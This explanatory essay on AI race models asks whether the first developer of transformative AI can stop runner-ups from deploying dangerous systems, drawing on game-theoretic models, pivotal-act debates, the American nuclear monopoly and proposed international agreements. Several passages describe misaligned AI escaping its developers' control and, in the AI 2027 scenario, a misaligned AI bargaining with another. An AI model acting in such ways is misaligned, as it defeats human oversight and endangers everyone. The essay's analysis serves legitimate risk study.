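# Runner-up developers and the spread of capabilities after the first transformative AI

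## Race models in which only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation Open Philanthropy used this comparison, as Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, but it is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds them vague about how much change is enough. Companies and governments are competing to build such systems, and researchers have modeled the competition mathematically, mainly to study how far developers will cut back on safety to win. Few of the models cover what happens after one developer wins and the others switch on systems of their own.

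The leader is the developer who reaches a given level of capability first. Any developer who reaches it later is a follower (often called a "laggard" in the models), and the closest follower is the runner-up. To deploy a system is to put it to use in the world. A catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster that harms everyone, whoever built the system. In many race models, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, an assumption called winner-only risk here. Follower risk is the chance that a developer who did not win deploys a system that causes a catastrophe.

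### The basic race

Later work usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Papers on AI races still cite it, including *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions at all) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins and builds its system first. Then comes a single draw of chance. With probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, the system works; with probability 1 − s it causes a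 catastrophe. (The 2013 report has c for capability and calls the difference a score. The notation here follows Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, who generalised the model.)

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives every team 0. A team that watches a rival win safely gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much the team loses from the rival's win on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's safe win.

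So the winner can expect a payoff of s, and each loser can expect (1 − e) times the winner's s. The loser's own safety level appears in neither expression. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that only the winning team's safety matters, because a team that got to a disastrous AI first by skimping on safety would have won the race. That explanation is reasonable for everything up to the finish, but it doesn't cover the month after.

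A worked example shows how much this leaves out. Two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. The lead is therefore 0.3, and enmity is 0.9. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − 0.3. Its payoff is then about s − 0.3, the chance that its rushed system works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − 0.9) × s, or 0.1 × s. Overtaking is better for the laggard when s − 0.3 is larger than 0.1 × s, which happens when s is above 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of about 0.33, because the laggard would overtake at a higher level and a lower one would add danger without being needed to win.

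Emery-Xu and colleagues also give the laggard's safety level in this equilibrium, for the limiting case where the better performer is certain to win. It is (1 − 0.9) × 0.33, or 0.03. Both developers then have a performance of 0.47 (0.8 − 0.33 for the leader and 0.5 − 0.03 for the laggard), and the leader wins by a negligible margin. The risk of catastrophe in the model is 67 percent, which is 1 minus the leader's safety level of 0.33.

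The model leaves out the risk from the laggard's system, which at a safety level of 0.03 would cause a catastrophe 97 times in 100 if it ran. The laggard can choose so low a level because its payoff when it loses depends on the leader's precautions and not its own. Its low safety level therefore matters only as a threat, which keeps the leader's safety level down to 0.33. A laggard that expected to deploy might well choose differently, so the laggard's 97 percent risk can't simply be added to the leader's 67 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues later drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a laggard uses a risky technology too.

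The example is sensitive to its inputs. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the reported risk falls to 40 percent. If the lead is 0.9 or more, the leader takes every precaution even at the original enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the leads that might occur, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Put two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 into their formulas, and the risk of catastrophe is zero when no team knows any capability, its own included. It is 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everything. More information makes this race more dangerous, which is the result the paper is best known for. (The ordering of the last two cases can flip when both enmity and μ are low.)

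Adding a third team to the race with full information raises the risk from 42 to 53 percent. The risk rises only because the gap between the best and second-best teams tends to be smaller when there are more teams, and a leader with a close rival cuts more corners on safety. If followers' systems could also cause a catastrophe, an extra competitor could add further risk through the system it eventually builds, but the formula doesn't include this.

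Newer models keep the assumption but change much else. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a state that pauses has none. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a catastrophe to be any amount worse than a rival's victory. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two settings (0.1), then pausing is the better response to a pausing rival once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, pausing is better only once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

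Both thresholds depend on there being at most one dangerous system. Roussel and colleagues assume this because the race in their model stops when one player succeeds. They acknowledge as a limitation that a losing player "might still try to develop their own ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and that this would change both the probability of losing control and the players' choices. They leave modeling this to future work.

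### Who generates the risk and who suffers it

The winner-only assumption is about the source of the risk, which is a separate question from who gets hurt. The two are easy to confuse because in the basic race model one team creates the risk and everyone is exposed to it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which both answers are different. The model is evolutionary, meaning that racers copy whichever strategies have been earning more instead of calculating an optimal plan. A race consists of many rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. An unsafe racer avoids the cost of safety and moves faster than a safe one, say 1.5 times as fast, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a racer that is always unsafe and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time. Unsafe racers face this risk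 whether or not they win.

When the race is short and the final prize is far larger than any other payoff, the outcome depends on two thresholds. If everyone is unsafe, everyone finishes 1.5 times as fast but keeps the winnings only with probability 1 − p, so the group does better by being safe once p exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. Safe racers can compete with unsafe ones only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 0.78. This second threshold is higher because an unsafe racer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe racing spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

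Here a loser's carelessness matters, but it harms only the loser, so no number of failures by unsafe racers amounts to a catastrophe in the sense defined above. Han and colleagues test a variant in which a setback spreads and removes some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and they report that this makes little difference in short races. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a safe racer who meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little left to lose in the setback. The variant also leaves payoffs unchanged when two unsafe racers meet. The result doesn't extend to disasters that kill the losers or destroy their country.

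In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), an experiment that grew out of this line of work, 338 people played competing companies in pairs. Each round they chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, but the risk applied only to players who won or tied. Players who lost the race kept their earnings from the rounds, even if they had chosen unsafe development every time.

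Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 percent had no detectable effect on how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more than players who were ahead. These patterns are suggestive at best, because they come from analyses the researchers had not planned and the effect of position is statistically fragile. If trailing does make people careless, runners-up may build their systems with the least care, and winner-only models leave those systems out.

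Even when only one system is ever deployed, it matters a good deal who suffers if it causes a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy. The first deployment ends the game, so the other player never deploys. Let V be the value of the technology, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage if it is not, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D, because the follower suffers the same damage. A player deploys once the first amount exceeds the second. The damage term is the same in both, so it does not affect the decision. With π at one half and I at 1, the players deploy as soon as V reaches 2, whether D is 10 or 10 million.

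If the damage falls on the deployer alone, coming second is worth zero, so D stays in the comparison, and with D at 10 the threshold rises from 2 to 12. Tan concludes that private liability for the deployer can restrain a race, whereas a shared disaster, however large, cannot. This conclusion depends on the follower having no influence on the danger. In the formula, the follower faces the same danger, 1 − π, whether it waits or acts, and it never acts later.

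None of these models covers follower risk, the case where every developer who deploys creates a risk that everyone suffers.

### What becomes of the loser's system

In the worked example, the leader's system has a one in three chance of working. Even if it does, a second team, nearly level with the first, has a system with a safety level of 0.03. The total risk stays at 67 percent only if that second system never causes catastrophic harm. Winner-only risk can mean four different things here, and the models seldom specify which.

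These models may assume that the loser stops developing its system once the race is won. That is the natural reading of a race that ends when one team finishes, and it suits a patent contest, where the runner-up has nothing left to win. It fits transformative AI less well, because a second system would still be very valuable to whoever had it, and a team that regards its rival's safe victory as 90 percent as bad as a catastrophe has strong reasons to continue.

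Another reason the loser's system might not cause a catastrophe is that someone stops the loser. Tan comes close to this by assuming that the first successful deployer dominates the other player militarily, politically and economically. This assumption about power is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies as a key issue whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

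A third possibility is that the loser deploys a harmless system. Once the race is over, the team can no longer win by rushing, so it could take the precautions it had skipped or copy the winner's. But a system with a safety level of 0.03 would need much more safety work, and the loser would have to choose to do it. The basic model doesn't include that choice, because each team sets its safety level once, before the race.

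Finally, the loser may deploy a system as dangerous as ever into a world that the winner has already protected well enough to limit the damage. The winner then needs no control over the loser, but it does need defences that work against a system it did not build, and they must be in place before the loser deploys it. The model gives the order of finish but no dates, though two teams that both have a performance of 0.47 would presumably finish close together.

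## What the first developer would have to do to end the danger from others

Closure is the point at which danger from all developers ends. Race models that count only the winner's system place closure at the first success, whatever the other developers are doing. Gan (2026) calls this first-arrival closure in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two rival countries that might pause AI development. Under the alternative, independent closure, each country's program keeps creating risk until it reaches its own final milestone. Gan uses first-arrival closure as the baseline but describes it as an assumption. It requires something, such as a defensive intervention, to end the danger from both countries when the first one finishes, and the model does not specify how that would work.

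The estimated risk depends heavily on the closure rule. If a leader developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, as Gan assumes in one scenario, a joint 24-month pause leaves a risk of 7 percent under first-arrival closure and 79 percent under independent closure.

The first developer to succeed can end the danger from others only if four conditions hold. Its advantage has to last longer than it needs to use it. Its system has to be able to prevent dangerous systems elsewhere or make them harmless. The developer has to be willing to use the system for this, and others have to let it. And that use must not itself be a catastrophe. If each condition were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. Nobody has good numbers for any of them, but all four together can be unlikely even when each seems fairly likely.

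### Why a safe first system might not be enough

Yudkowsky (2022) makes the best-known argument that a careful first developer must do something about the others. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) to kill everyone. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, Yudkowsky expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay the danger, because weaker ones would later be able to destroy the world too.

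Building a weak, harmless system doesn't help either. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is also harmless, but making one doesn't stop the laboratory that will catch up in six months. The leader therefore needs a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example is to burn all GPUs, the processors that AI runs on. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how powerful the leader's system would have to be, not as a recommendation.

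Yudkowsky also argues that there is no "weak pivotal act", meaning a way to stop every other project with an AI too weak to be dangerous. If people could stop the other projects without a very powerful AI, they could do it now. Otherwise, he argues, they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves, and they can't assume such a system is weak enough to be safe.

The two years and six months are Yudkowsky's own guesses. The argument comes with a very pessimistic view of how likely an AI is to turn on its makers, but it also works with less pessimistic assumptions. If five followers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23 percent.

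In 2022, Holden Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the leader's choice between two risks. Its own system may have dangerous goals if it deploys (action risk), and someone less careful may deploy instead if it waits (inaction risk). Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expects to have transformative AI within a year. It then has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

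In Karnofsky's account, the danger continues after Magma builds a powerful and safe system. Until its system is safe, Magma works on safety, guards against theft, seeks deals with rivals and gives other developers evidence about the risks. Once it has a system that is both powerful and safe, Magma and an international agency try to reduce the risk from everyone else. This second phase ends only when that risk is low worldwide. It can last longer than Magma's original lead because Magma keeps improving its systems throughout.

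Whether the leader should deploy depends heavily on closure, that is, on whether a successful deployment would end the danger from others. Suppose that if the leader waits, there is a 30 percent chance that someone else causes a catastrophe. If a successful deployment would end that danger, deploying lowers the total risk as long as the leader's own system has less than a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a successful deployment would only cut the danger from others to 20 percent, the leader's own risk has to be below 12.5 percent. If it wouldn't change the danger from others at all, deploying can only add risk. A leader who wrongly assumes closure will therefore accept too much risk from its own system. Karnofsky adds that developers will find it easy to believe their own systems are the safer ones.

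### How long the lead lasts

A lead is useful only if it is longer than the time the leader needs to act. Suppose the leader needs three months to become confident that its system is safe, one month to decide what to do and get permission, and four months to do it. With a six-month lead, it would finish two months after the follower could deploy. It could finish in time by skipping most of the safety checks, but then it would be giving a very demanding task to a mostly untested system. Even a six-month lead may be generous, since the leader in the worked example of the basic race model wins by a negligible margin.

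The case for a useful lead rests mostly on AI speeding up AI research. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field, and makes half of that progress in the last three months. A follower exactly six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished, which would be a very large difference in ability. But the follower speeds up too and still finishes six months later, so the acceleration gives the leader a much more capable AI but no more time to use it before the follower catches up.

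People have long disagreed about whether gaps this large are realistic. Many expect progress to be gradual and spread over many projects, with enough trade and theft between them that the runners-up are never far behind. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) argues that even gradual progress could put one project decisively ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to expect the first developer's lead to be short. If each improvement is harder to make than the one before, catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, and a follower can also train on the leader's outputs. Theft may matter even more. The paper places AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and only the top level would keep out a determined attack by a powerful state. A company can't reach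 that level with a few months of quick fixes. A state that steals the leader's model can eliminate a two-year lead almost immediately, provided it has the chips and the skill to run it.

### Whether one system can stop the others

The usual term for a lead this powerful is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a technological and other superiority large enough for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give a decisive military and economic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he treats this as a reason for democracies to stay ahead of China.

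The first developer doesn't need to run the world to stop dangerous AI projects. In the discussion below KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant imagined a dominant AI that left human affairs alone except to block disasters that would end them. But if a single hidden AI project can cause a catastrophe, the developer has to find every one, which is more than world domination requires, since an empire can survive a few hidden rebels.

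In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output at 10,000 times. A developer spending 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase to reach that fraction. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it came as a surprise, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

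Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step will be decisive. Very advanced AI might be enough to overwhelm a country that has today's systems, but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. In their example, a developer at capability level 30 may need its rivals to be stuck at level 15. They also cite a view that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a country has to manufacture. Faster progress in robotics would weaken that view.

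How much power the leader needs depends on how it means to end the danger.

Forcible prevention means destroying or disabling other projects. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, lists hacking into competitors and deleting their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to get them shut down, and threatening to do any of these. Force works even on a rival who will not listen, and the leader doesn't need a defence against the rival's finished system. But the leader must find every project in time, including those in countries with nuclear weapons.

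Defensive use lets the followers' systems run but limits the harm they can do. The leader's AI might find and repair security holes, develop vaccines quickly, or watch for signs that another AI is misbehaving. Safe systems in wide use would also compete with dangerous ones for money and allies. One reader of Critch's essay asked why these defenses would not be enough, since a safe leader could also deter attackers and use its head start to grow faster than they do. The same reader later conceded that the argument has a serious weakness, because safety takes time and money, so a careful leader might lose its advantage to a careless follower.

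How well defence works also depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Karnofsky raises the possibility that dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. The leader would then have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment, which would again require force or an agreement backed by force. Defences might build up gradually with each generation of AI, in which case the danger from other developers wouldn't end on any particular date.

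The leader can try to persuade followers by demonstrating what its AI can do, publishing evidence of danger and giving away its safety methods, but the followers still decide what to do. Persuasion takes few resources and threatens nobody. It works best if most developers are unaware of the danger rather than reckless, and if making a system safe takes little extra effort. Even if a safe system took only 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would still worry that one of many developers would skip the extra work.

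An agreement binds developers to rules that others can check and enforce. It is the only one of these methods that doesn't need a leader with a finished system, because governments can sign it before anyone has transformative AI. It prevents the danger only while the parties comply, and only if it covers everyone who could build a dangerous system.

### Whether the leader would act, and whether others would let it

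A developer who believes that the next project will kill everyone has a very strong motive to stop it. Critch reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that AGI companies should shut down their rivals by force. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* defends the idea, arguing that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future, so somebody has to act deliberately. No such act has ever happened, but that is weak evidence against the idea if the situation is new.

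Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that AGI is dangerous and that if the first group builds a safe one and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he doesn't think it follows that the first group should destroy the others' hardware. He argues that long before a company has AGI, it will have surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate every developer, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

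Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those people would find it hard to trust outsiders and, after a while, each other. Employees who left would take news of the plan to other companies. Rivals would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder to be first. In 2022, Critch was relieved that none of the leading AI companies seemed to endorse such plans.

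Critch thinks humanity should have ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but objects to AGI companies being the ones planning to build them.

One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Most people who favour a pivotal act would rather persuade the United Nations or someone else with authority, but don't believe this will happen in time. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many states and companies each contribute part of the solution. For example, one might design the pulse devices while others install them in their own territory and secure the internet.

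Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, and sharing the work among many institutions doesn't answer them. But Critch claims that sharing the work is safer and more practical than one developer acting alone, and that can be true even if both approaches need some coercion. People would not accept from a company the coercion they accept from governments under agreed rules. Yudkowsky and Critch mainly disagree about whether governments will act soon enough.

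A powerful company would struggle to get permission to act, whatever its intentions. Christiano thought that an economically dominant AI firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing the assets of others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect rival states to consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres if they believe that a decisive advantage is close. A leader that convincingly threatens to end the race may therefore lose its lead.

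### Whether ending the danger would be a disaster in itself

Some ways of stopping a follower would do little damage. Disabling chips is less destructive than bombing the buildings that house them, and shutting down an AI that is already attacking people breaks fewer norms than shutting down every AI that might attack. A government acting under a treaty could also give warnings and allow appeals. Most people would accept wrecked hardware if the alternative were really human extinction.

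The leader has to trust its own system to carry out the destruction. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AGI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it safe. A developer can let a system fail a million times in a simulation, but it can't practise burning all GPUs, because the world would notice the first failed attempt. Yudkowsky would accept a system that could do the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so an act that succeeded by his standard could still be one of the worst events in history.

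The first developer's attempt to end the danger from others could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could help one country locate another's nuclear missiles and submarines, which would tempt the first to strike and the second to launch before it lost them. A nuclear war could start this way even if neither country wanted one. A leader in AI that quietly gained this ability for defense would look to outsiders much like one preparing to attack.

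Nobody could stop a leader strong enough to stop everyone else, and it might use its power to dominate other countries permanently. Its later systems might also fail even if the first one was safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect dangers such as misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and misuse to recur at later stages of development. First-arrival closure therefore depends on the winner's future systems as well as the losers'. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference who wins because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

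### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, studies the bomb projects for insights into later transformative technologies, including AI. The monopoly is also a useful test of whether a first developer can end the danger from others, because the United States had a powerful technology, a real lead and officials who wanted to use it.

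A leader that intends to act before its rivals catch up has to know roughly when that will be, and most of the American government didn't know this about the atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the secretary of war that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, eight weeks before the Soviet Union tested one.

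Soviet spies shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years, still far short of twenty. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists of its own, and a shortage of uranium, as well as of knowledge, slowed its work. The American government also helped somewhat by publishing an official account of its project within a week of Hiroshima.

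Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used those four years to prevent a Soviet bomb. One thought that a quick attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, could have given America control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing a huge territory and much of its industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by taking the rest of Europe.

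The American military's own analysis supports the sceptic. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attacks to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The United States also had too few bombs to use its lead when it was longest, with only nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and the lead was almost gone by the time it had well over a hundred.

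Some people wanted to try anyway. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with one unless it accepted international control. President Truman's government never adopted the idea, which would have meant starting another enormous war, this time against a recent ally, with a good chance of losing Western Europe.

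The government did try to reach an agreement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, with penalties for violators that no country could veto. America would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government, which was well into its own bomb project, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. It also wouldn't give up its veto, since it expected the other members to outvote it. The Soviets saw the plan as requiring the follower to stop while the leader still had the weapon, and the negotiations failed.

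So force was too weak and would have caused too much loss, and the agreement required trust that neither side had. The danger therefore remained, but deterrence and some luck have so far prevented nuclear war, which is a point in favour of defensive approaches to AI.

The comparison with software is poor in several ways. A lead in AI could vanish much faster, because a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model at once, while the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after stealing a bomb design. But a leader with advanced AI might also do much more with four years than Truman could. Thirteen bombs could not find Soviet laboratories or make more bombs, whereas the leader could run many thousands of copies of its AI and set them to work on espionage, defence and better AI.

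Detection would probably be harder. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test within days, whereas a training run leaves no such traces, although the largest data centres are difficult to hide. The biggest difference is that deterrence may be less effective. Soviet leaders could choose not to use their bomb because they feared retaliation, but a developer whose AI escapes its control no longer chooses what the AI does, and threatening the developer may not deter the AI.

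### Who relies on closure today

Advocates of racing rely most heavily, often without saying so, on the assumption that the first developer can stop its rivals. If the purpose of winning is to prevent a careless or authoritarian rival from deploying dangerous AI, the winner has to be able to do that. The decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes would give the winner the means, but not the willingness or the permission.

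In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, ending the danger from others depends on having a lead. One of its two endings is human extinction. In the other, which leaves very few people in power, an American company slows down and makes its system safe, while its Chinese rival's system turns out to be misaligned. The American AI is stronger and makes a deal with the Chinese one. The Chinese system still runs, but it does no catastrophic harm because it is too weak to do better than the deal it is offered.

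In the group's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), an agreement, rather than the winner, ends the danger from other developers. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

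Plan A would also spread power over more companies and countries, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). This would make domination by one winner less likely, but it would increase the number of developers whose systems have to be safe when the pause ends. The plan works only if five years are enough to solve the safety problem and the rules bind all of those developers afterwards. Inspectors would not have to find every chip, because a secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage while both sides have far larger legal stocks. If governments dismantled the chip industry instead, the same project might be decisive.

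*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development can go ahead safely. While the agreement holds, no developer should get as far as transformative AI, so nobody would have to rely on the first developer's power or restraint.

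Both proposals require willing governments. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A depends on political leaders adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and thought the US government was more likely to take over the AI companies. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

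## How safety choices change when the loser's system counts too

If other developers still pose a danger after the first success, a risk estimate should include the loser's system. How much this changes the estimate depends on how the two systems' risks combine and on how both developers adjust their precautions once they know that both systems count.

### Four ways to combine two risks

In the worked example of the basic race, the leader has a safety level of 0.33 and the laggard 0.03. Suppose both keep these levels. If only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, the risk is 67 percent, as before.

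If overall safety is the average of the two levels, 0.33 and 0.03, it is 0.18 and the risk is 82 percent. If overall safety is the lower of the two levels, the risk is 97 percent. This rule fits systems with a common flaw, where anything that makes the safer one fail makes the other fail too. If the two systems fail independently, overall safety is the probability that both work, which is 0.33 × 0.03, or about 0.01, and the risk is 99 percent.

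If both systems run and either can cause a catastrophe alone, the total risk is at least the risk from the worse system, which is 97 percent here. An average would instead fit, for example, a world where only one system ever faces the dangerous test and a coin toss decides which.

The choice of rule still matters a good deal when developers are careful. If the winner's safety level is 0.95 and the loser's is 0.90, the four rules give risks of 5, 7.5, 10 and 14.5 percent, so the highest is nearly three times the lowest.

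None of these figures is a forecast, since both developers might choose other safety levels if they knew that both systems counted.

### Giving the loser's safety some weight

Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the basic race between two states and add luck. The better performer no longer wins every time. A state with performance k₁ (its capability minus its safety level) beats a rival with performance k₂ with probability

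e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Economists call a formula of this kind a contest success function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5, 73 percent when it is 10 and over 99 percent when it is 50. The basic race is the limiting case where m is infinite.

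Decisiveness rises as researchers learn which line of research will work and what steps remain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American scientists could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a rise in decisiveness. In their model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by skimping on safety when a small lead matters.

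Luck also changes the best-known result of the basic race, that more information makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, telling both states each other's capability raises the risk only when m is above about 6. Below that, it lowers the risk, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

The model then lets the loser's safety count. Real races often involve several risky tests, and losers run some of them. The United States lost the race to launch the first satellite in October 1957, failed with its own attempt that December and succeeded about two months later. To represent this, Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average:

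overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

At a γ (gamma) of 1 only the winner counts, and at 0.5 both count equally.

The effect is easiest to follow when neither state knows how capable either of them is, so that both choose the same safety level. A little more safety lowers a state's chance of winning, and it matters in two situations. Half the time the state wins, and its extra safety has a weight of γ. Half the time it loses, and its extra safety has a weight of 1 − γ, in a world that is worth only 1 − enmity to it. Working through this trade-off, each state chooses the safety level of the winner-only race multiplied by

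γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity).

At an enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.55, which cuts safety by 45 percent. At an enmity of 0.2, the same change cuts safety by only 10 percent. The cut is smaller if the states were already taking every precaution, since safety can't go above 1. For example, if the formula gives 1.2 for the winner-only race at an enmity of 0.9, the states choose 1 in that race and 0.66 with equal weights (γ = 0.5), a cut of 34 percent.

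The increase in risk can be large. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, switching from winner-only risk to equal weights raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 46 percent at an m of 5, and from 11 percent to 51 percent at an m of 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. Precautions benefit both states, and each state has less reason to take them when the outcome also depends on the other state's precautions. They compare it to air pollution. Since 1985, countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides. The researchers attribute the difference to each country keeping more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

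### How much depends on the averaging

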